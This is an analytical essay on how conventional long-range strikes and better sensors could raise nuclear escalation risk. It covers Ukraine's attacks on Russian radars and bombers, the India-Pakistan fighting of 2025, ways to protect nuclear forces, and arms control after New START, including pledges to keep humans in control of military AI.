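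Ukrainian officials said that the radars were watching their forces in the south. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, found this only partly convincing. The Armavir radar faces away from most of Ukraine, but it could probably detect American-supplied missiles on their way to Crimea, though those missiles seemed to be getting through anyway. The Orsk radar faces Kazakhstan and is too far away to help Russia in Ukraine.

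The strikes probably did little to weaken Russia's warning system, which has some redundancy. Acton worried more about what Moscow would conclude from them. Russian leaders believed that Washington directed Ukraine's targeting, and a former deputy prime minister, Dmitry Rogozin, speculated that the United States had known about the attacks or even ordered them. But according to Liang, American officials had complained to Ukraine about the strikes. Russia's deputy foreign minister threatened an "asymmetrical response".

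Acton thought nuclear use was unlikely because it would be disproportionate. He thought a worried Russia was more likely to make new nuclear threats or put its forces on higher alert. He also asked American officials to imagine how they would react if someone attacked one of their own warning radars. The Trump administration had threatened that it might use nuclear weapons in response to such an attack.

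Ukraine has continued to attack Russian surveillance sites. In November 2026 its military intelligence service struck one in the Smolensk region that monitors air and space activity, according to Militarnyi's *Defense Intelligence of Ukraine Confirms Strike on Russian Aerospace Surveillance Facility* (2026). It is unclear whether the site also helps warn of nuclear attack.

### The attack on the bomber bases

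On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked four air bases deep inside Russia, including one in Siberia and another in the far north, with small drones it had smuggled into the country. The Security Service of Ukraine ran the operation, which it named Spiderweb, after more than 18 months of preparation. A source in the service told the Kyiv Independent that the drones were inside wooden cabins on trucks (*Destroyed Russian bombers seen in first satellite images after Ukrainian drone strike*). The trucks parked near the bases. The service's *June 1, 2025* puts the number of drones at 117.

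Ukraine didn't need pervasive sensing to find the bombers, because they were parked in the open. The attackers stayed hidden, and no radar used to detect missiles or aircraft at the border would have detected their approach.

Accounts of the drones' autonomy differ. OSW's *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation* (2025) describes AI-based guidance and an autonomous take-off, and calls the attack the first mass use of such weapons. The Kyiv Independent's source described a remote launch. Both could be right if a person gave the signal and software flew the drones out of the trucks. Either way, people had chosen the bases and the moment during months of planning. It is unclear from these accounts whether software also chose which aircraft to hit or only steered the drones in the last seconds.

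The losses were much smaller than Ukraine claimed. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) drew on imagery and statements by foreign officials, and The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* compared satellite pictures with footage from the drones.

| Who counted | Aircraft | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine | 41 | Claimed destroyed |
| The Insider, from drone footage | Up to 23 | Destroyed |
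| The Insider, from satellite images | 15 | Destroyed |
| OSW | 13 | 12 bombers and a transport plane, destroyed or damaged |
| Liang | 12 | 11 bombers and a transport plane, destroyed |
| US officials, cited by Liang | About 10 | Destroyed |

Even a Ukrainian security official claimed only that at least 13 aircraft were destroyed, with more damaged. Higher counts may come partly from including every aircraft that a drone reached, since a small explosive charge can put a hole in a bomber without destroying it.

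Estimates of the share of the fleet vary even more widely. OSW puts the loss at nearly 10 percent of the strike potential of Russia's long-range aviation. CSIS cites experts who thought Ukraine might have damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of the strategic bombers fit to fly. The higher figure corresponds to a count of 40 aircraft, far more than the images show, and excludes the many bombers already out of service. A loss of seven Tu-95s, the larger of the two types Ukraine hit, matches the drop in Kristensen and Korda's estimate of the long-range fleet.

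Losing seven long-range bombers barely affects Russia's ability to retaliate, because most of its long-range warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines. Ukraine also had an ordinary military reason for the attack, because Russia had been using bombers from these bases to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. But the Security Service of Ukraine has since called the operation particularly significant because it destroyed part of Russia's "nuclear triad". A Russian officer could quote that statement to present the raid as an attack on the nuclear deterrent.

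### How Russia responded

President Putin told President Trump by telephone on 4 June that he would "have to respond", according to Axios' *Putin tells Trump he'll hit Ukraine back for surprise drone attack* (2025). He didn't mention the airfields in public that day. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Confirms Putin Raised Retaliation to Ukraine’s Airbase Attacks* (2025) reports that he instead accused Ukraine of terrorism over deadly bridge bombings. On the night of 5 June, Russia fired more than 400 drones and over 40 missiles at Ukraine, by Ukraine's count. Russia had carried out similarly heavy attacks before the raid.

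Russia's nuclear policy allowed it to threaten much more. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists conditions in which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is an attack on critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation. This condition could cover attacks on warning radars and perhaps bombers, though Russia could still have retaliated with its other forces.

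Another condition is a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. The Spiderweb drones took off inside Russia, so the raid didn't strictly meet this condition. Ukraine's ordinary salvos of 100 to 150 drones come closer to meeting it.

The same policy treats an attack by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear one as a joint attack, so it mattered whether Washington had been involved. A Kremlin aide quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump warns Putin will seek revenge for Ukrainian drone strikes* (2025) said Trump had told Putin that the United States received no advance notice of the strikes.

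Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened "the very existence of the state", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The 2024 version requires only a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, an analysis from the Polish research institute PISM, presents the change as an attempt to intimidate NATO that probably did not make nuclear use in Ukraine more likely. Russia's behaviour in June 2025 fits that reading. However, the doctrine permits nuclear use without requiring it, so Russia's restraint in one case does not show how it would respond to the next attack.

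### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan came closer to the situation Acton and Press worry about, because both have nuclear weapons and each attacked the other's territory. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist camps, and stressed that it had not targeted the Pakistani military. Pakistan shot down some Indian aircraft, though the two governments disagree about how many.

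Over the next two days, each side attacked the other with drones. India struck Pakistani air defences, and Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Israeli-made Harop loitering munitions. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in a single night. With drones, both governments could hit back without losing more pilots, which probably made each exchange less serious. But drones also helped keep the exchanges going, and the damage to air defences made heavier attacks easier.

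Those attacks came on 10 May. India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan fired missiles at Indian bases. Reports spread that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls the nuclear arsenal, but the defence minister said no meeting had taken place. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to the prime minister, later said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an Indian BrahMos missile flying towards Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. He had a political reason to dramatize the danger, but the flight time of a fast cruise missile between neighbours is very short.

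The fighting stopped that afternoon after senior officers of the two armies spoke by telephone. Trump announced the ceasefire and took credit for it. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two armies had settled the matter between themselves.

Kristensen and Korda judge that both governments deliberately kept the fighting conventional. This is convincing for the first days, when India chose its targets narrowly and publicly explained its choice. But India went from striking camps to striking bases with suspected nuclear missions in four days, which is less reassuring. Pakistan's habit of storing its warheads separately may have helped, because it could suffer damage to an air base without losing a nuclear weapon.

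### When conventional missiles do too much damage, or run out

Long-range conventional weapons could lead to nuclear use through the damage they are meant to do, as well as through the incidental damage that entanglement concerns. Strategic Simplicity's *Conventional Long-range Strike, Defense, and Strategic Effects*, a newsletter essay written after the 2026 attacks on Iran, considers weapons with a range of over 500 kilometres. It calls their effects "strategic" if they destroy an opponent's will or ability to continue the war, and it describes three ways such effects could lead to nuclear escalation.

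First, more countries are acquiring such weapons, so more governments can escalate a war on their own. Suppose each of five allies has a 5 percent chance of ordering a strike that the enemy finds intolerable. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 23 percent (1 − 0.95^5). The radar strikes of 2024 are a small example, because Ukraine carried them out with its own weapons and the United States objected.

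An attacker can also misjudge what its opponent will tolerate. Iran stopped fighting after 12 days in June 2025, but in 2026 it kept fighting and threatened shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The essay attributes the difference to higher stakes, since the second attack aimed to bring down the government. A nuclear-armed state in that position might have responded with nuclear weapons.

Finally, a country may run out of conventional missiles or interceptors. The United States reportedly used more than 200 interceptors to help defend Israel during 12 days of fighting in June 2025, and Israel probably used over 100 of its own. At that rate of about 25 a day, a country with 600 interceptors would run out in 24 days, and its leaders might see a nuclear threat as the only way to stop the missiles getting through.

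Misjudging the opponent seems the most worrying of the three, because it has already happened, with an opponent that had no nuclear weapons. Running out of weapons has so far mostly slowed wars down. Russia fires many of its long-range weapons about as fast as it makes them, and Ukraine replaced missing shells with drones. But neither was a nuclear-armed state that was losing badly.

The essay's remedy for shortages also brings back Press's problem. It recommends that NATO have enough long-range weapons to strike important Russian command posts, most of which Ukraine has not attacked. Such strikes might defeat a Russian invasion quickly, but they are also the kind most likely to damage Russia's control over its nuclear forces. Acton suggests that NATO could reduce its need for such strikes by keeping more troops in the Baltic states, although Russia would find that provocative too.

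### Why did none of these conflicts go nuclear?

The absence of nuclear use in the radar strikes, the bomber raid and the India-Pakistan conflict is weak evidence of safety. If the three were comparable tests and each had carried a 10 percent risk of nuclear use, there would still have been a 73 percent chance (0.9^3) that none turned nuclear. At a 20 percent risk each, the chance would have been about half.

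A longer record would help, and Kroenig and Massa are right to look for one. Thirty comparable attacks without nuclear use would be strong evidence against a 10 percent risk per attack, since a risk that high would produce such a record only 4 percent of the time. But a 1 percent risk would produce it 74 percent of the time, so the same record would be little evidence against that. A 1 percent risk per attack is still far too high, given what a nuclear war would do.

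The cases are also a biased sample. Governments choose targets that they expect to get away with hitting, and the United States restricted what Ukraine could do with American weapons partly because it feared escalation. The sample therefore leaves out the attacks most likely to provoke a nuclear response, because nobody has ordered them.

These conflicts probably stayed conventional more because of limited aims than because of any general habit of restraint. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so its strikes on radars and bombers could not be the start of a Ukrainian first strike. They would have been alarming only as part of an American one, and Russia had little other reason to expect that. India could in principle have followed its strikes with nuclear weapons, but it began with targets outside the Pakistani military, and the fighting ended before Pakistan lost control of its forces or much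 territory. In a war between the United States and China, the country attacking radars and command posts could plausibly follow with a large nuclear strike, and the attacks might continue for weeks.

Restraint also mattered. Russia has had years of opportunities to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and has not, even after embarrassing attacks on forces it considers vital.

There is little public evidence that better surveillance reassured anyone, although it could have. After the attack on Armavir, Russia's remaining radars and satellites would have shown that no American missiles were following, which is a good reason for its enemies not to attack those sensors. The United States could have used satellites to check whether Russian mobile launchers were leaving their garrisons after the bomber raid. But the known reassurance in June 2025 came from a telephone call. Putin could learn from sensors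 which aircraft were burning, but not whether Washington had known about the attack. At Nur Khan, a radar could track the incoming missile but not show what kind of warhead it carried.

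## What can states do when they fear their forces can be found?

A government that fears for its nuclear forces has many ways to protect them, but some of the quickest also make war more likely. A good remedy makes retaliation more certain without making the opponent more afraid of attack. Backup transmitters do this. Sending every launcher into the forest during a crisis also makes retaliation more certain, but it makes the opponent more afraid. Agreements could help both sides, but by late 2026 no treaty limited American, Russian or Chinese nuclear arsenals, and governments had agreed on little beyond general principles.

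| Remedy | Does it make retaliation more certain? | Does it make an opponent more afraid? |
|---|---|---|
| More missiles and warheads | Yes, if the new ones are hard to destroy | Yes, especially if they are accurate |
| Constant high alert | Yes, against a surprise attack | Somewhat, but less once it is routine |
| Sudden dispersal in a crisis | Yes, once the launchers are hidden | Yes, at the worst moment |
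| Delegated authority to fire | Yes, if an attack could kill the leaders | Yes, because a local officer might fire |
| Bomber shelters | A little | Hardly |
| Defences around missile fields | Yes | Somewhat, if they might also protect cities |
| Backup communications | Yes | Hardly |
| Quieter submarines | Yes, but only after many years | Only if they might patrol near its coast |

### Building more weapons

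If one in ten of its warheads would survive a first strike, Southland needs about 1,000 to have 100 left for retaliation. If better sensors cut the share to one in 20, it needs 2,000. Northland can't tell whether Southland wants the extra warheads as spares or for an attack, so it has a reason to build more too.

Unlike building new mobile launchers, adding warheads to old silo missiles doesn't give an attacker more targets to find. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, calculate that the United States could add 400 warheads to its silo missiles by putting three warheads instead of one on half of them. They accept that this wouldn't protect the missiles. It would also make the missiles with three warheads more attractive targets, since destroying one silo would remove all three.

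China has expanded the most, with hundreds of new silos and about 620 warheads. Fear of an American first strike is a plausible reason, but Perry World House notes that China's motives are still uncertain. North Korea shows no interest in slowing its missile programme, and in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal too.

### Alert, dispersal and delegation

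Suppose Southland keeps ten of its 100 launchers in the field and the rest in garrison. A surprise attack destroys everything in garrison, and each launcher in the field has an 80 percent chance of surviving, so about eight survive. If Southland kept 40 in the field, about 32 would survive. Keeping more launchers in the field wears out trucks and crews and puts more live warheads on the roads. But an opponent can get used to a force that is always out. Britain and France keep submarines at sea all year, and other states don't take these routine patrols as a sign of war.

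Russia has done something like this by keeping more of its mobile launchers in the field. China seems to be moving towards launch on warning, a riskier kind of alert in which a state fires its missiles when it detects an incoming attack, before they can be destroyed. The United States can also launch on warning, but Lieber and Press explain that it designs its forces to ride out an attack even at peacetime alert levels. That approach is safer but expensive, because it requires many spare weapons and a very robust command network.

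Sudden dispersal is more alarming than constant alert because the opponent sees a change and may expect an attack. Press warns that switching on emergency communications can cause the same alarm. China and Pakistan would probably have to make the most visible changes, because they would need to move stored warheads as well as trucks. They could make these moves less alarming by practising them often in peacetime with dummy warheads, though an opponent would learn from watching.

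Dispersal also doesn't help much if the launchers can't fire without an order from a leader who has been killed. Press points out that someone below the top leadership must therefore be able to launch, which creates a risk of unauthorized use. If 50 crews could fire on their own and each had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so wrongly during a crisis, the chance of at least one wrongful launch would be about 5 percent (1 − 0.999^50). Delegation may discourage an enemy from attacking the leadership, since the crews could still retaliate. But it also gives an enemy advancing on those crews a reason to destroy them quickly.

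North Korea has publicly gone the furthest toward automatic retaliation. A law it passed in September 2022 orders an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. Nobody outside the country knows whether crews could fire without an order from Kim Jong Un, who may want enemies to believe they could even if they can't. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand was a more cautious design because it still left the launch to an officer. Pakistan says it keeps central control over its weapons, but there is little public evidence about how much authority its officers would receive in a war.

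### Protection that threatens others less

Ukraine's 2025 raid worked partly because Russia had parked its bombers in the open. Shelters strong enough to stop small drones would have saved many of them, and sheltering a bomber doesn't make it any readier to take off. Shelters give much less protection against a large missile, and almost none against a nuclear one. American bombers are also exposed because the Air Force keeps them at a few bases, though it can disperse them when tension rises. Roofs would make bombers harder to count from space, but that matters less now that no treaty limits bomber numbers.

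Interceptors can protect a missile field more easily than a city because they only have to save some of the silos. Suppose Northland aims two warheads at each of Southland's 100 silos, and Southland has 40 interceptors that never miss. Southland secretly assigns two interceptors to each of 20 silos and saves all 20. Northland doesn't know which 20 they are, so it needs 200 more warheads, for a total of four per silo, to get two through to each one. Southland could then assign four interceptors to each of ten silos and save those instead.

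Real interceptors sometimes miss, but Southland would still have the advantage of choosing in secret which silos to defend. The interceptors can also have a short range, because a silo can survive an explosion that would wreck a town. An opponent may still suspect that the radars could support a defence of cities.

Backup communications are probably the best value of all. In the earlier example, losing three of Southland's four transmitters in a conventional war left only a 50 percent chance that a launch order would get through after a nuclear strike. If Southland had started with eight, losing three would have left five, and a 97 percent chance that the order would get through (1 − 0.5^5). Its leaders would have had much less reason to panic over the damage, or to let local crews decide when to fire.

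Chinese military researchers have drawn a similar lesson from the attacks on Iran, according to Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war*. They recommend spreading out command posts, adding backups and building networks that can reroute data when part of the system fails. Their articles are about conventional war and don't prove that the armed forces have adopted these ideas. Some technical studies also consider local posts that keep control after losing contact with headquarters. In a nuclear force, such a post would be a safeguard if it could only relay coded orders, but another form of delegation if it could write them.

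Quieter submarines protect a force very well, but replacing a fleet takes decades. They also threaten opponents, because a submarine that is hard to hear in mid-ocean is also hard to hear near an enemy's coast, from which its missiles could reach their targets within about ten minutes. Navies could reduce the fear of such an attack by promising to keep missile submarines far from other countries' shores, though their quietness makes that promise hard to check.

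### Gottemoeller's options

Gottemoeller sets out military and diplomatic responses in *The Standstill Conundrum*. The military ones include better concealment and decoys, active defences, electronic countermeasures and tougher weapons. She thinks new technology may help the defender as much as the attacker, because hitting a large moving force all at once would still be extraordinarily difficult. But she accepts that no defence is perfect, and says only that some weapons would "likely survive to retaliate. Maybe."

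One of her military options is to interfere with an adversary's command system. This might stop an attack, but it does badly on the second test because the adversary could easily mistake the interference for the start of an attack.

Her first diplomatic option is "sanctuary", a promise by nuclear states not to target one another's retaliatory forces. The promise would be hard to verify, since the United States can assign a missile to a new target within minutes. It would also conflict with American policy. Lieber and Press explain that the United States aims its nuclear weapons only at military targets, and many of the most important targets are the forces that the promise would protect.

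Her second option is to make retaliatory forces more predictable by exchanging information, setting up secure links between leaders, and discussing how each side protects its weapons. The links are the easiest of these. The discussions are riskier, because a government that explains how it hides its launchers may help others find them. Gottemoeller also suggests extending the old rule against interfering with verification satellites to newer kinds of sensors. That would protect early warning and make treaties easier to check, but it would also protect the sensors used to find launchers.

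Her third option is to limit technologies and weapons, though she admits that the history of technology control is discouraging. She also wants to keep limits on nuclear weapons.

### After New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, though it counted each bomber as one warhead. Its expiry on 5 February 2026 left the two largest arsenals without limits for the first time in over half a century (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*).

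President Putin had offered to keep to the limits while the two countries negotiated. President Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Just after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. That period ended in August without a new treaty. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

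Warhead limits can help protect hidden forces as well as silos, so they partly make up for the lack of any limit on sensors. Lieber and Press estimate that the United States could add 900 to 1,400 warheads to its existing land- and sea-based missiles. By Li's figure of eight to 16 warheads per launcher, those could cover the roads around another 56 to 175 mobile launchers. China has 132 long-range mobile launchers. The United States would still need to have seen each launcher within about the previous 14 minutes.

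On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement included no limits on weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and Croucher notes that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. China has always rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. That would leave the United States with about 1,700 of its 3,700 usable warheads. Xi's public statement left out China's usual demand that the others make deep cuts first. The omission may signal some flexibility, but it is weak evidence.

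The Arms Control Association's editorial proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their forces and add no warheads to existing missiles. A freeze would restrain counterforce without exposing anyone's hiding places. Satellites could count silos and submarines, but counting the warheads on a missile would require inspectors. China would have to accept a permanent disadvantage, so it would probably want something in return.

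### Keeping people in control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Donald Trump and Xi appear to have gone further, agreeing that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In September the two countries had also agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

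The Arms Control Association points out that the principle of human control still has no agreed definition or means of enforcement. It wants a binding commitment and technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks that would stop AI from taking steps that lead to nuclear escalation. It also wants the nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That would probably do more to protect human judgement than any rule about software, because a president with 11 minutes to decide is formally in control but may have little choice except to trust the machine's assessment.

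Outsiders can't easily verify that humans control a state's nuclear weapons, because a command centre looks the same whichever program it runs. Verification matters less here than it would for a limit on missiles, since most governments have their own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. A pledge to keep humans in control is least likely to restrain governments that think an attack would kill their leaders.

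A government can also look for faults in its own system without waiting for an agreement. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* urged every nuclear-armed state to carry out regular, independent reviews of its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use. Earlier reviewers could assume that engineers had fully tested the equipment and that it would behave as designed. AI weakens these assumptions, and few people understand both advanced AI and nuclear operations.

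A review should also cover the intelligence and planning software that shapes a president's view of a crisis, even if none of it can launch a missile. These reviews do well on both tests because they can fix faults that would block a genuine order and faults that might cause a false one.

### Limits on tracking and autonomous weapons

States could agree not to follow one another's missile submarines, to keep attack submarines out of certain waters, or to keep their satellites away from early-warning satellites. The United States, Russia and China have no general agreement of this kind. Following a submarine works best when its crew doesn't notice, so a state might never know that its opponent had broken the agreement. If it did find out, complaining would reveal how good its sensors were. A rule about satellites would be easier to check, since several countries can track objects in orbit.

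Limits on software are even harder to verify. Older treaties counted silos, bombers and submarines, which are large and take years to build. A program that recognizes missile launchers fits on a disk, and a state could remove it before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards. Inspectors would need to examine the code and its training data, which would show them what the program could and couldn't find. Even governments that were obeying the rules would be reluctant to reveal this.

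Armies also need the same tools for conventional war. A satellite that can follow a missile launcher can follow a supply truck, and a program that recognizes one can learn to recognize the other. The Chinese researchers who study Iran want their military to use AI to combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals so it can strike faster. The American armed forces want the same. Neither country is likely to accept losing a conventional war to reassure the other that its nuclear missiles are safe.

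Perry World House thinks people often exaggerate these obstacles. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement wouldn't go out of date within months, and commercial AI already has public testing standards that a treaty could use. This is a good argument for agreements on testing and human control, but it is less convincing for limits on tracking, where governments most want to keep their real performance secret.

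Talks on autonomous weapons have made little progress. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on the weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But in November, American and Russian opposition kept a UN arms conference from agreeing on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The states agreed to keep talking and left open whether any future rules would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

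Even a strict ban on weapons that choose their own targets would do little to protect nuclear forces, because a weapon needs only terminal guidance to hit a parked bomber.

### Should the United States keep improving its counterforce?

Lieber and Press think the United States should keep and gradually improve its ability to attack enemy nuclear forces. If North Korea used one nuclear weapon against a military base during a war, a threat to destroy North Korean cities in return might be hard to believe, because North Korea could then fire at American or allied cities. A threat to destroy North Korea's remaining weapons would be more believable, and carrying it out might save many lives. Allies who doubted that the United States would respond might also build their own nuclear weapons.

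The Pentagon seems to share some of this thinking. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, said the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation. Limited options don't have to be counterforce, but accurate weapons aimed at military targets are an obvious choice.

Lieber and Press don't want an unlimited build-up, though. Under present policy, the United States would retaliate only against military targets, even if an enemy had destroyed American cities. It therefore needs enough warheads to absorb a Russian attack, hit hundreds of hardened Russian sites, and still deter China. Every new Chinese silo adds another target. Lieber and Press propose threatening cities in response to the most extreme attacks, which would take only about 100 surviving warheads per enemy, and keeping counterforce for smaller wars and weaker opponents.

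Critics object that deliberately targeting civilians would be illegal and would appal American allies. Some also call it unnecessary, because many military targets are inside cities and the present plans would already kill millions. Lieber and Press reply that the present plans amount to "targeting cities, without targeting cities". They argue that this pretence spares nobody and creates demand for more weapons.

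Lieber and Press's proposal removes one reason to build more warheads, but it does less to prevent an arms race than they suggest. China has to plan for what American weapons can do, regardless of American policy on retaliation. Lieber and Press would maintain a counterforce arsenal large enough for Russia, which they call "more than adequate" against China, and would keep improving it. Von Hippel's worry about encouraging pessimistic planners in Moscow and Beijing therefore still applies.

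Counterforce does badly on both tests, because it frightens opponents and does little to help American weapons survive. Its supporters have to justify it with the limited attacks it might deter and the damage it might prevent. That case is much stronger against North Korea than against Russia or China, which are far harder to disarm. But North Korea has the most reason to fire early or delegate launch authority to its crews. The United States also can't easily improve its counterforce against North Korea alone, since the same satellites, drones and accurate missiles would threaten China.
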